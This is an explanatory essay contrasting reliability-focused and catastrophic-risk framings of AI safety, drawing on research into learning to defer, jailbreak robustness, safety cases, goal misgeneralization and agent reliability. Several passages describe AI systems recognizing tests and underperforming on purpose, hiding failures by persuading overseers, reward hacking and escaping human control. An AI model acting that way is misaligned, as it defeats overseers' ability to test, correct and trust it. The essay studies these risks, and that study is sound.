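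Their most realistic picture test simulated a typical online worker by drawing from the labels that fifty real workers had given each CIFAR-10 test picture. The simulated worker alone was right 95.2% of the time. The worker and the classifier together reached 96.3%, with the classifier handling about half the pictures at 99.2% accuracy. The simpler method reached 95.1%, no better than the worker alone.

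The medical test was less realistic. The researchers used a public set of chest X-rays and simulated a radiologist who is always right when the X-ray shows a support device and right 70% of the time otherwise. They reasoned that patients with these devices may have a medical history that the radiologist knows about. Across five conditions, the joint method's best AUC was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than the simpler method's. But software had taken the labels from written reports, the practice that led to many errors in the NIH collection, so being "right" here partly means agreeing with the software.

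No real doctor received a case in any of these tests. A real doctor might do worse than her past record suggests once she sees only the difficult cases, or might get tired of them. The rule is also trained on past data, so like any other model it can fail when conditions change. If a new scanner raised the model's error rate on easy cases from 10% to 30%, a rule trained before the change would keep giving the model those cases. The pair would then err on 25% of all cases, more than the doctor would alone.

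Combining a model with a fair-minded person can also make decisions less fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flag hateful or offensive tweets and measured how much more often each one wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated moderator equally accurate on both kinds of tweets. When the simpler method combined the two, the gap grew to 0.449. The researchers' own method did not reduce it significantly. A company that adds human moderators to make its system fairer therefore has to measure the combined system.

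Learning to defer is still an active field. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work that extends it to several experts, limits on each person's workload, conditions that change over time, and question answering with language models.

### Who uses explanations

Like the Center, Leclerc and colleagues aimed to serve people with no expertise in machine learning, and they wanted those people to be able to read the software's results. But their evidence that the software is easy to use comes from their own work with it, including the one-day mug experiment.

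For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organizations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organizations used them. The explanations mostly went to machine-learning engineers checking their own models, not to the people affected by the decisions. Of the eight uses the paper describes in detail, five were for engineers and three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts or content moderators.

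The interviewees gave several reasons. Explanations often conflicted with what experts in the subject believed, partly because the models had learned spurious patterns. Such a conflict can help an engineer find a fault, but it would only confuse a customer. Some explanations were too slow to compute while a user waited, and others could reveal private information. Many organizations also had no clear idea of what they wanted an explanation for. One researcher felt that management promoted the idea strongly, and in some places explanations became a formality.

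None of the interviewees' organizations had deployed a tool that explains a model as a whole, although some had studied such tools. Their explanations covered one prediction at a time, for example by identifying which facts counted most against a loan application. Sparse final layers are mainly a tool for understanding the whole model, and 3DB is meant to find a model's general weaknesses. Both came out of the same research community a year or more after the interviews, so the interviews cannot show whether companies later adopted them. The interviews do suggest that engineers would be the natural users, and Madry's group also presented the tools that way. Wong and colleagues wrote that they wanted to help "model designers" find unexpected behaviour.

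Engineers can pass on the benefit by repairing a model before a doctor uses it. But the doctor then has to trust the engineers, because she cannot check the model herself.

### Do people take the right advice?

In many workplaces, a model gives advice on every case and a person makes the final decision. The person must judge case by case who is more likely to be right, as the learned rule does in Mozannar and Sontag's system. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

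The hospital example shows how much this skill matters. If the doctor and the model make their mistakes independently within each kind of case, both are wrong in 50 of the 1,000 cases and they disagree in 350. The doctor is right in 200 of those disagreements and the model in 150. A doctor who always knew whom to believe would make only 50 mistakes, compared with 150 under the learned rule and 250 if she always followed the model. To match the learned rule, she would have to settle about 71% of the disagreements correctly, compared with the 57% she gets right by ignoring the model.

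The skill is hard to measure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when a person's first answer already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. In the example, that rules out 650 of the 1,000 cases. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures: how often people switch to the AI's answer and how far they move towards it. Both show how much people rely on advice, but not whether they should have. Some studies instead compare people's accuracy with and without the AI. That can hide wrong switches, because a doctor who switches wrongly 60 times and rightly 60 times ends up with the same score.

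Recent results suggest that people often judge advice by the wrong signs. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of AI systems that explained their answers. Explanations of correct answers tended to show that the system had understood the question and reasoned coherently, but the teams were swayed more by surface features, such as quotations in an explanation. When a team had a wrong answer and one of the AI systems agreed with it, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. Overall, though, the study found that teams were suitably cautious but sometimes too conservative.

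These were question-answering teams, not doctors, and hospital staff know far more about their subject. But subject knowledge did not make the teams better at using AI. Teams in the middle of the range best balanced over-reliance and under-reliance, while some of the strongest rejected too much good advice and some of the weakest accepted too much bad advice. If the same holds in medicine, a hospital that gave a model only to its most skilled doctors could gain little from it, because they would be the most likely to ignore it when it was right.

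## How does a reliability framing differ from a catastrophic-risk framing in principle?

Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on its own patients, corrects faulty labels and trains its doctors to know when to overrule the model. The hospital then has roughly what the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning set out to build, a system "safe, robust, and reliable enough to be confidently and responsibly deployed". If the model only reads X-rays, even someone mainly worried about catastrophe would probably be satisfied. But if it can write software and act on the internet, that person would also want to know what else it can do, who could use it for harm, and whether it might act against the people who run it.

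The reliability framing and the catastrophic-risk framing can therefore lead to different decisions about the same system. They differ on five points:

| | Reliability framing | Catastrophic-risk framing |
|---|---|---|
| How to count harm | How often the system fails, sometimes weighted by cost | How large and how permanent the worst outcome could be, even if it is rare |
| Where failure comes from | Mistakes on rare, changed or altered inputs | Misuse and misalignment as well as mistakes |
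| Who the adversary is | An outsider who tampers with inputs or training data | A user who wants to do harm, or the system itself |
| Whether people can see and correct failures | Usually, by retraining the system or switching it off | Perhaps not in time |
| What evidence permits release | Measured performance in the conditions of use | An argument that the system cannot cause the harm, or that safeguards would stop it |

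### Frequent small failures and rare large ones

Ranking two systems by error rate can put them in the wrong order. Suppose system A fails once in 100 uses and each failure costs $1,000, while system B fails once in a million uses and each failure costs $1 billion. The expected loss, or average loss per use over a very long run, is the failure rate times the cost of a failure, which is $10 for A and $1,000 for B.

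| | Failure rate | Cost of one failure | Expected loss per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 in 100 | $1,000 | $10 |
| System B | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 billion | $1,000 |

System B fails 10,000 times less often than system A, but its failures cost 100 times more per use on average. To match system A's average cost, system B could fail only once in 100 million uses. The number of uses matters too. If people use system B a million times a day, the chance of at least one billion-dollar failure on any given day is 63%.

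The reliability framing allows this calculation, and the case for robust fraud detectors also depended on weighting mistakes by their cost. The two framings differ more deeply over losses that can't be averaged out. The owner of system B could in principle insure it, since premiums from many uses would pay for each disaster, but insurance can't cover a loss that leaves nobody to pay or collect a claim.

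### Mistakes, misuse and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the sources of harm by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In a mistake, the system does not know that its output will cause harm. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In misuse, a user tells the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly does something its developer did not intend, with "knowingly" defined broadly enough to cover even an instinctive bias picked up in training. The paper also lists structural risks, which arise among many people, organizations or AI systems when no single one is at fault.

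Most of the research described so far was about mistakes. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can greatly reduce them. They also expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, and at least one large example counts against it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes how automated trading systems in the 2010 Flash Crash overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and wiped a trillion dollars off stock values within minutes. The paper presents the crash as an accident, with no attacker.

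The sources of harm also call for different and sometimes opposite remedies. Shah and colleagues list greater capability as one remedy for mistakes, since a more capable agent would be more likely to notice that the power line needs maintenance. But it makes misuse worse, because the agent would also be more useful to someone who wanted to cause a power cut.

Even a perfectly obedient system can be dangerous, because some people have terrible goals. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that advanced AI that is well aligned with human goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason. They believe alignment methods could in principle avoid this side effect, but that many current ones plausibly increase the risk. One of their remedies is robustness, a central aim of the Center. A reliable system is safe against misuse only if its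 job includes refusing some users and it does so dependably.

### The system as victim, tool or opponent

The reliability framing has always included an adversary. In the CPS-VO summary of *Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, an award MIT held from 2018 to 2021, researchers asked whether machine-learning systems would be "sufficiently reliable and resistant to malicious tampering". They had in mind an outsider attacking the model, and they could quantify the outsider's power by limiting how much each pixel could change.

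In misuse, an adversary uses the model as a tool. The two framings overlap here because misuse often starts with an attack on the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusal. A successful jailbreak is a robustness failure, even though the resulting harm falls on someone else.

In misalignment, the system itself is the adversary. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an "untrusted insider", like an employee who might steal from the company. They limit what it can access and monitor what it does, so that it can do little damage even if training has failed to give it the right aims. Adversarial training has no direct counterpart to these safeguards. It prepares a model for a specified range of changed inputs, whereas a system that plans its own actions could do things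 its developers did not anticipate.

### Can people correct a failure in time?

The reliability framing usually assumes that failures are visible and do limited damage, and that developers can learn from them what to repair. One example is the sepsis alert that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argues that a system's potential for harm depends on how much it does by itself. It describes systems that only make recommendations to people as having relatively limited potential to cause harm, whereas those that directly control something, such as an industrial process, can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

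Even when recovery is possible, lessons from a failure come too late for the people it harmed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the saying that "aviation regulations are written in blood" and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Shah and colleagues reject learning from failures when the harm is on the scale of humanity, because developers cannot wait to see such harm before deciding how to prevent it. They accept that this means preparing for dangers before there is clear evidence that systems have the abilities to cause them.

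It is hard to find out whether precautions against an event that has never happened were needed, or whether they would have worked. Shah and colleagues' partial answer is that AI abilities have not grown in huge sudden jumps, so developers can test safeguards on today's systems and correct their assumptions as the systems improve. This approach depends on abilities continuing to grow without such jumps.

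A misaligned system could also hide its failures. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that knows its answers are wrong but presents them so convincingly that its human overseers accept them. A spurious feature, by contrast, does not become harder to detect when a hospital tests for it.

### What testing can prove

Eric Wong of Madry's group described the "full stack" of reliability as diagnosing problems, specifying the changes a system must withstand, verifying its properties and training it to be robust. This work leads towards a measured level of performance, which is easy to obtain for system A. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100 uses, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure.

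For system B the number is about three million. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small

If p is one in a million, n is about three million, and a single failure raises it to about 4.7 million. A system that passed the test could still have an expected loss of up to $1,000 per use. Showing that system B's expected loss is as low as system A's would take about 300 million trials. A company could run that many for a program that answers in a second, but hardly for an agent that works on a task for days.

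The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three million X-rays from one hospital would violate this assumption, because the model could rely on the same metal marker in all of them. The problem is worse if the system can tell a test from real use. Suppose it recognizes 99% of the tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Then only 30,000 of the three million trials show how it behaves in use, and 30,000 trials without a failure can show at most that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. At $1 billion per failure, the expected loss could be as high as $100,000 per use. If the system recognizes every test, even a billion trials could not distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one, because both would pass them all.

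For these reasons, people who hold the catastrophic-risk framing often ask for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries, so it is not specific to one framing. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for misuse. In one, the developer argues that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm. In the other, the system has that ability, and the developer argues that its safeguards will hold, using determined attempts to break them as evidence.

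An inability argument also rests on tests, but the tester wants to know whether the system can ever succeed at a harmful task, rather than how often it fails at its job. A model that writes a working cyberattack once in 100 attempts is very unreliable at it, but an attacker who can check each result and try 300 times has a 95% chance of getting one. Poor performance is therefore only weak evidence of safety, and a system that recognized the test could perform badly on purpose.

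A safety case is only as strong as its weakest assumption, and it relies more on judgment than an error rate does. Shah and colleagues concede that although attempts to break a model's safeguards can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, researchers do not yet know how to turn that measurement into an estimate of overall risk.

### The case that the difference is one of emphasis

Amodei and colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems* partly to get away from arguments about superintelligence. They wanted to study accidents, meaning harm that nobody designed, and thought that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for this and could make discussions speculative and imprecise. Their running example was a robot that cleans offices, and they used it to illustrate five problems:

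- It may knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean (negative side effects).
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It has to tell rubbish from belongings, although people can only check its choices occasionally (scalable oversight).
- While trying out ways to mop, it must never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
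- Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

The *WILDS* datasets measure the last of these problems, and reward hacking is a small version of the worry about misaligned AI. Amodei and colleagues expected all five to become more important as systems grew more capable and autonomous. On this view, research on the office robot's problems also addresses the larger danger.

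Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a similar joint agenda five years later. They divided the work into robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that safely pursue human values, which are hard to specify) and systemic safety, which covers wider threats such as cyberattacks. The problems they listed included both self-driving cars that misread a stop sign on somebody's shirt and models with hidden abilities. But they defined the field by its "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", and said that it could not rely only on earlier engineering practices, because developers do not write a learned model's rules and cannot fix it with a short patch.

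In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to settle the matter by counting papers. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of about 2,800 papers. They sorted these into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, the subject of much ordinary robustness research. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which covers machines that resist correction and includes the few papers directly about existential risk, the risk of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and power plants.

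The count is good evidence that researchers publish a great deal of safety work without catastrophe in mind. It is weaker evidence of how large a share of the field that work makes up. One of the search terms was "robust", which would bring in many papers on noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the search also ended in November 2023 and largely left out preprints, company research and the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place.

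Researchers who work on the same topics can still apply different rules about what to release. Two engineers can use the same method for detecting unusual inputs, but one may approve a system because it rarely fails while the other holds it back because of what it could do.

### The case that the difference is one of substance

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, used the tools of reliability engineering to argue that existential risk differs in kind from other risks. They measured reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so a 99% success rate is two nines and a 99.9999% success rate is six. They wrote that in many settings the remaining risk is acceptable past some level of reliability, but that no such level exists for existential risks because people cannot tolerate even one failure.

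If catastrophes happened at random at a constant rate, each extra nine of reliability would make civilization last ten times longer on average. Cutting the annual chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, for example, would raise the average from 100 years to 1,000. Improvements therefore stay valuable long after a hospital or a bank would have stopped paying for them.

They also divided risk into parts:

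Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using safer chemicals, the exposure by building far from towns, and the vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that if people lost control of a very powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and the risk would then be limitless. This part of the argument is weak, because they present the formula as notional, and dividing by zero gives the same infinite answer for a likely disaster as for an almost impossible one. The point about nines doesn't depend on this part of the argument, only on the premise that some losses are permanent.

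Hendrycks and Mazeika's more practical disagreement with the reliability framing is over what counts as progress. General improvements in a model often raise its safety scores. On ImageNet, for example, more accurate models tend to be better at spotting unusual inputs. Under the reliability framing, this would simply be a gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider its effect on safety unclear, because a more intelligent system can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. They want safety researchers to show that their methods improve safety more than they improve general ability.

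Leading developers now apply a similar distinction. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company requires stronger safeguards once a model's abilities cross a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, as its Astra model did for cyberattacks in September 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases, requirements for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and then to public use. The company also trains its most advanced models without live internet access because it does not yet fully rely on their alignment. These rules take effect long before anyone can assess how well the product works for customers.

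Other companies and lawmakers have taken similar steps. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's policy at the time called for an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had reduced the risks from models that pursue misaligned goals. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "catastrophic" risks under a California law and "systemic" risks under the EU's AI Act, so the distinction is now a legal one for some models.

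On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the leading developers agree on common limits. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), the company wants every developer to show that it has adequate safeguards before moving to each new level of capability, starting with proof that people can adequately monitor the system's behaviour. Altman called for limits on "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". A limit on capability makes little sense in the reliability framing, where a more capable system is normally better.

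These are companies' statements about themselves, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to want limits that also bind its competitors. The statements show that the distinction affects how developers write their release rules, but they cannot show that the rules work.

On balance, the two framings differ in emphasis during research and in substance when a developer decides whether to release a system. Both require robust models, honest tests and ways to spot unusual inputs. But standards of dependable performance give a developer no reason to withhold a system that does its job well, even if someone else, or the system itself, could use the same abilities to cause harm.

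### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that equating AI safety with existential risk may drive away researchers who approach safety from other directions, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who reject predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures. Critics can raise these concerns without denying that catastrophe is possible.

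Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, go further and propose a definition of AI safety that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including bias, privacy violations and economic damage. They reject what they call the Catastrophic Conception, which confines the field mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems. They worry that this narrower definition leads to lower priority for work on present harms and less influence on policy for the experts who do it.

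They also reject the Engineering Conception, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and is close to the reliability framing. That conception would leave out theoretical work on how advanced systems might come to seek power, and proposals such as licensing models by the amount of computing used to train them. If their objection is right, the reliability framing is also too narrow.

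The usual defence of concentrating on catastrophe is that it is a division of labour. Shah and colleagues limit their plan to severe harm because it needs different methods, but they say other risks also matter. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to prefer problems that others neglect, and rare disasters are easy to neglect because most people never experience one.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's own count partly supports this reply. If peer-reviewed safety research is mostly about noisy data, attacks and monitoring, talk of catastrophe has not crowded those topics out of the journals. The complaint is more plausible for policy and public debate, where attention is scarcer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini support the complaint mainly by quoting researchers' and organizations' descriptions of the field, which shows how people talk about the field but not how funding was allocated.

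They recommend judging every project on its merits. This is sensible, but somebody still has to compare a hiring tool that is unfair to thousands of people today with a small and uncertain chance of a disaster that affects everyone, and the two framings differ on that comparison.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Goal misgeneralization is a failure under both framings. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained game-playing agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In the game CoinRun, the character starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored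 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes a failure, goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for the wrong aim. Under the paper's formal definition, the agent's reward must be low in the new conditions, and its behaviour must be more probable under a model of agents pursuing some reward than under a model of programs pursuing none. A "goal" here is a pattern in behaviour, so the definition does not depend on whether the agent wants anything.

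The agent made the same mistake in other games:

- **Cheese in a maze:** An agent that had always found the cheese in the top right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- **Lines and gems:** Another agent had learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.
- **Keys and chests:** An agent earned points only for opening chests, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worth nothing.

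As with the metal marker and pneumonia in the chest X-rays, the end of the level predicted the reward in training but not afterward. More varied training data, also a familiar remedy, helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result, and scattering the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), another team reported success with an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without receiving any reward there.

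Adding varied levels works if the developer already suspects that the agent is following the wrong cue, and further learning requires access to the new conditions. Even when the researchers varied the cheese's position within an area near the corner, the maze agent kept using location as a guide until that area was quite large.

A strict reliability score would treat an agent that falls into lava and an agent that runs past the coin as equal failures, since neither gets any points. Langosco and colleagues counted them separately because they think the second kind may be more dangerous. An incompetent agent can only cause accidents, but a competent one with the wrong aim can use its skill to bring about a bad result. They extend this argument to future systems that might seek power or deceive their operators in pursuit of such an aim. Their experiments do not test that extension, which rests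 on theoretical arguments.

Goal misgeneralization is therefore a reliability problem in its cause, and it becomes a catastrophic risk only if the system is capable enough and has enough access to do great harm. Better training can reduce the total number of failures while increasing the share in which the system skilfully pursues the wrong goal. A developer who reports only the failure rate would miss this change, so a release test for a capable agent has to record what the agent did when it failed as well as how often it failed.

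## Does making models more reliable make catastrophe less likely?

Even a small gain in reliability can greatly extend what an agent can finish. An agent that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and cannot fix its mistakes will finish a 100-step task in about 37% of attempts, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000. If developers cut its error rate to 0.1% per step, it will finish the shorter task 90% of the time and the longer one 37% of the time. The same calculation applies whether the agent is building a website or carrying out a cyberattack.

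Reliability research could make catastrophe less likely by preventing accidents, or more likely by making harmful plans easier to complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gave agents' failures on long tasks as one reason AI systems could not yet escape human control. Better reliability would remove that obstacle.

### Where the official classification puts the two risks

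Bengio and colleagues wrote their assessment for governments, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. They sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. They count both reliability failures and loss of control as malfunctions, but cover them in separate chapters.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described reliability issues as products failing to do what they are meant to do, for example by inventing facts or giving inaccurate medical information. It also listed bias as a malfunction, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to that edition. The 2026 edition left bias out when it narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI ability.

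Loss of control means one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues say this differs from the unwanted behaviour of today's systems, because a system would need much greater abilities and would have to use them to undermine oversight. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

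On this account, loss of control depends on three conditions: the system has the necessary abilities, it tends to use them against human control, and its surroundings give it the opportunity. Making an agent more reliable on long tasks gives it more of the necessary abilities, but training it to follow instructions dependably should weaken any tendency to resist control. To improve reliability, Bengio and colleagues recommend testing agents in closed environments and monitoring their actions, which also reduces their opportunities.

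Some failures fit both chapters. Bengio and colleagues use the game-playing agent that ran past the coin to explain how a system can become misaligned, although a spurious feature in its training data caused the failure. The way experts classify the two problems is not evidence that solving one would reduce the other.

### Which kinds of robustness come free with capability?

If models became robust simply by becoming more capable, developers would not need separate research on robustness. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether robustness rises with capability across dozens of models. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The co-authors include Hendrycks and Mazeika, who had asked researchers to keep the two separate.

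The team gave each language model a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the weighted combination of results that best captured the differences between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models. For image models, the capability score was accuracy on ImageNet. The team then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. The team treated any correlation below 40% as low.

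| Robustness test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Language questions collected because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and added sentences that fooled earlier models | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar changes from stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks found by calculation | −28.4% |
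| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Small pixel changes calculated to fool the model | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |

More capable models did better on fixed collections of hard examples, but they were no better at resisting jailbreaks or pixel changes calculated with projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry and colleagues used PGD attacks in adversarial training in 2017, so this result supports the Center's emphasis on worst-case performance. The jailbreak results are also relevant to catastrophic misuse.

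The negative signs deserve less weight. With 26 models, a correlation has to exceed about 39% in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Two of the three jailbreak results are weaker than that, so they show only that robustness did not improve. The PGD result is stronger evidence because it comes from 63 adversarially trained image models, and it fits the trade-off between robustness and accuracy that image researchers had already found.

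In the same study, more capable models knew much more that would be useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. On a test of this knowledge, scored so that knowing less is better, the correlations with capability were −87.5%, −81.1% and −86.0%. Jailbreaks worked about as well on more capable models as on weaker ones. This supports the catastrophic-risk framing, because ordinary progress increased the hazard without making models harder to jailbreak.

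All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and some were very small. Ren and colleagues advised researchers to repeat the measurements as training methods change, since a new way of training models to refuse could alter the pattern.

### Two years of gains in accuracy

A newer comparison covers agents but not deliberate attacks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench's simulated airline service desk. The researchers dropped the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

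They wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Suppose agent X always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20, while agent Y succeeds on every task in four attempts out of five. Both are 80% accurate, but only X's users can learn which tasks to keep away from it. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the study's measure is

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

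Agent X scores 1 and agent Y scores 0.36. The table lists what the researchers did for each part of reliability and what they found.

| Part of reliability | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low for all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped well with tool failures and new formats, but many still stumbled over rewording |
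| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Newer models stated more realistic confidence, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules in the τ-bench records | Newer models broke far fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

The overall reliability score, which averages the first three parts, rose only slightly over 24 months. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

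Even this small rise may partly reflect higher accuracy. The predictability score is one minus the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that is right half the time and always says "50%" scores 0.75. One that is right 90% of the time and always says "90%" scores 0.91, although neither agent's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, a closely related score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a purer measure of how realistic the models' confidence was had a correlation of only 20.1%.

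Madry's own later work supports this. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 paper he co-wrote, *Do large language model benchmarks test reliability?*, for the finding that popular tests measure capability but not reliability.

These results support the reliability framing's central claim that dependable behaviour needs work of its own, but they are only weak evidence about catastrophe. The study covers two sets of tasks, each with one software setup, and uses a language model to judge safety. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and realistic about its confidence while pursuing goals its users did not intend. They consider a good reliability score necessary but not sufficient for release.

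They kept safety out of the overall average so that many good results could not hide a rare disaster. Their separate safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

with severity graded 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits the most serious kind in 1% of tasks. Because the scale stops at 1, no single failure can count for more than four minor ones. That may be reasonable for an airline's service desk, but it could not distinguish a leaked customer record from a failure a million times as costly.

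### Random failures and consistent ones

The danger of an unreliable agent also depends on how it goes wrong. Suppose two agents each have to issue a $100 refund. Agent C always pays $110. Agent D pays $90 half the time and $110 the other half, so on average it pays the right amount. Statisticians divide the average squared error of such a system into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. Both agents have an error of 100, but C's is all bias and D's is all variance. If the company runs D four times and pays the average, the variance drops to 25, but averaging doesn't reduce C's error.

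In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this division to study how advanced AI is likely to fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal would make errors that are mostly bias, while an erratic system's errors would be mostly variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", so agent C scores 0 and agent D scores 1. For questions with a fixed list of answers, they adapted the formula to work with probabilities.

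The researchers gave models such as Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually repeating each one at least 30 times. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer-than-typical reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

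Making models larger did not solve the problem. In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more consistent as the models grew, while errors on the hardest questions tended to become more random, though the second trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to copy an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

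Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. This is the best experimental support for the reliability framing, since random errors can be reduced by familiar methods such as averaging, checking and correction. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. But they note that an agent acting in the world often cannot undo a step and try again. Accidents can also be very large, as in the 2010 Flash Crash.

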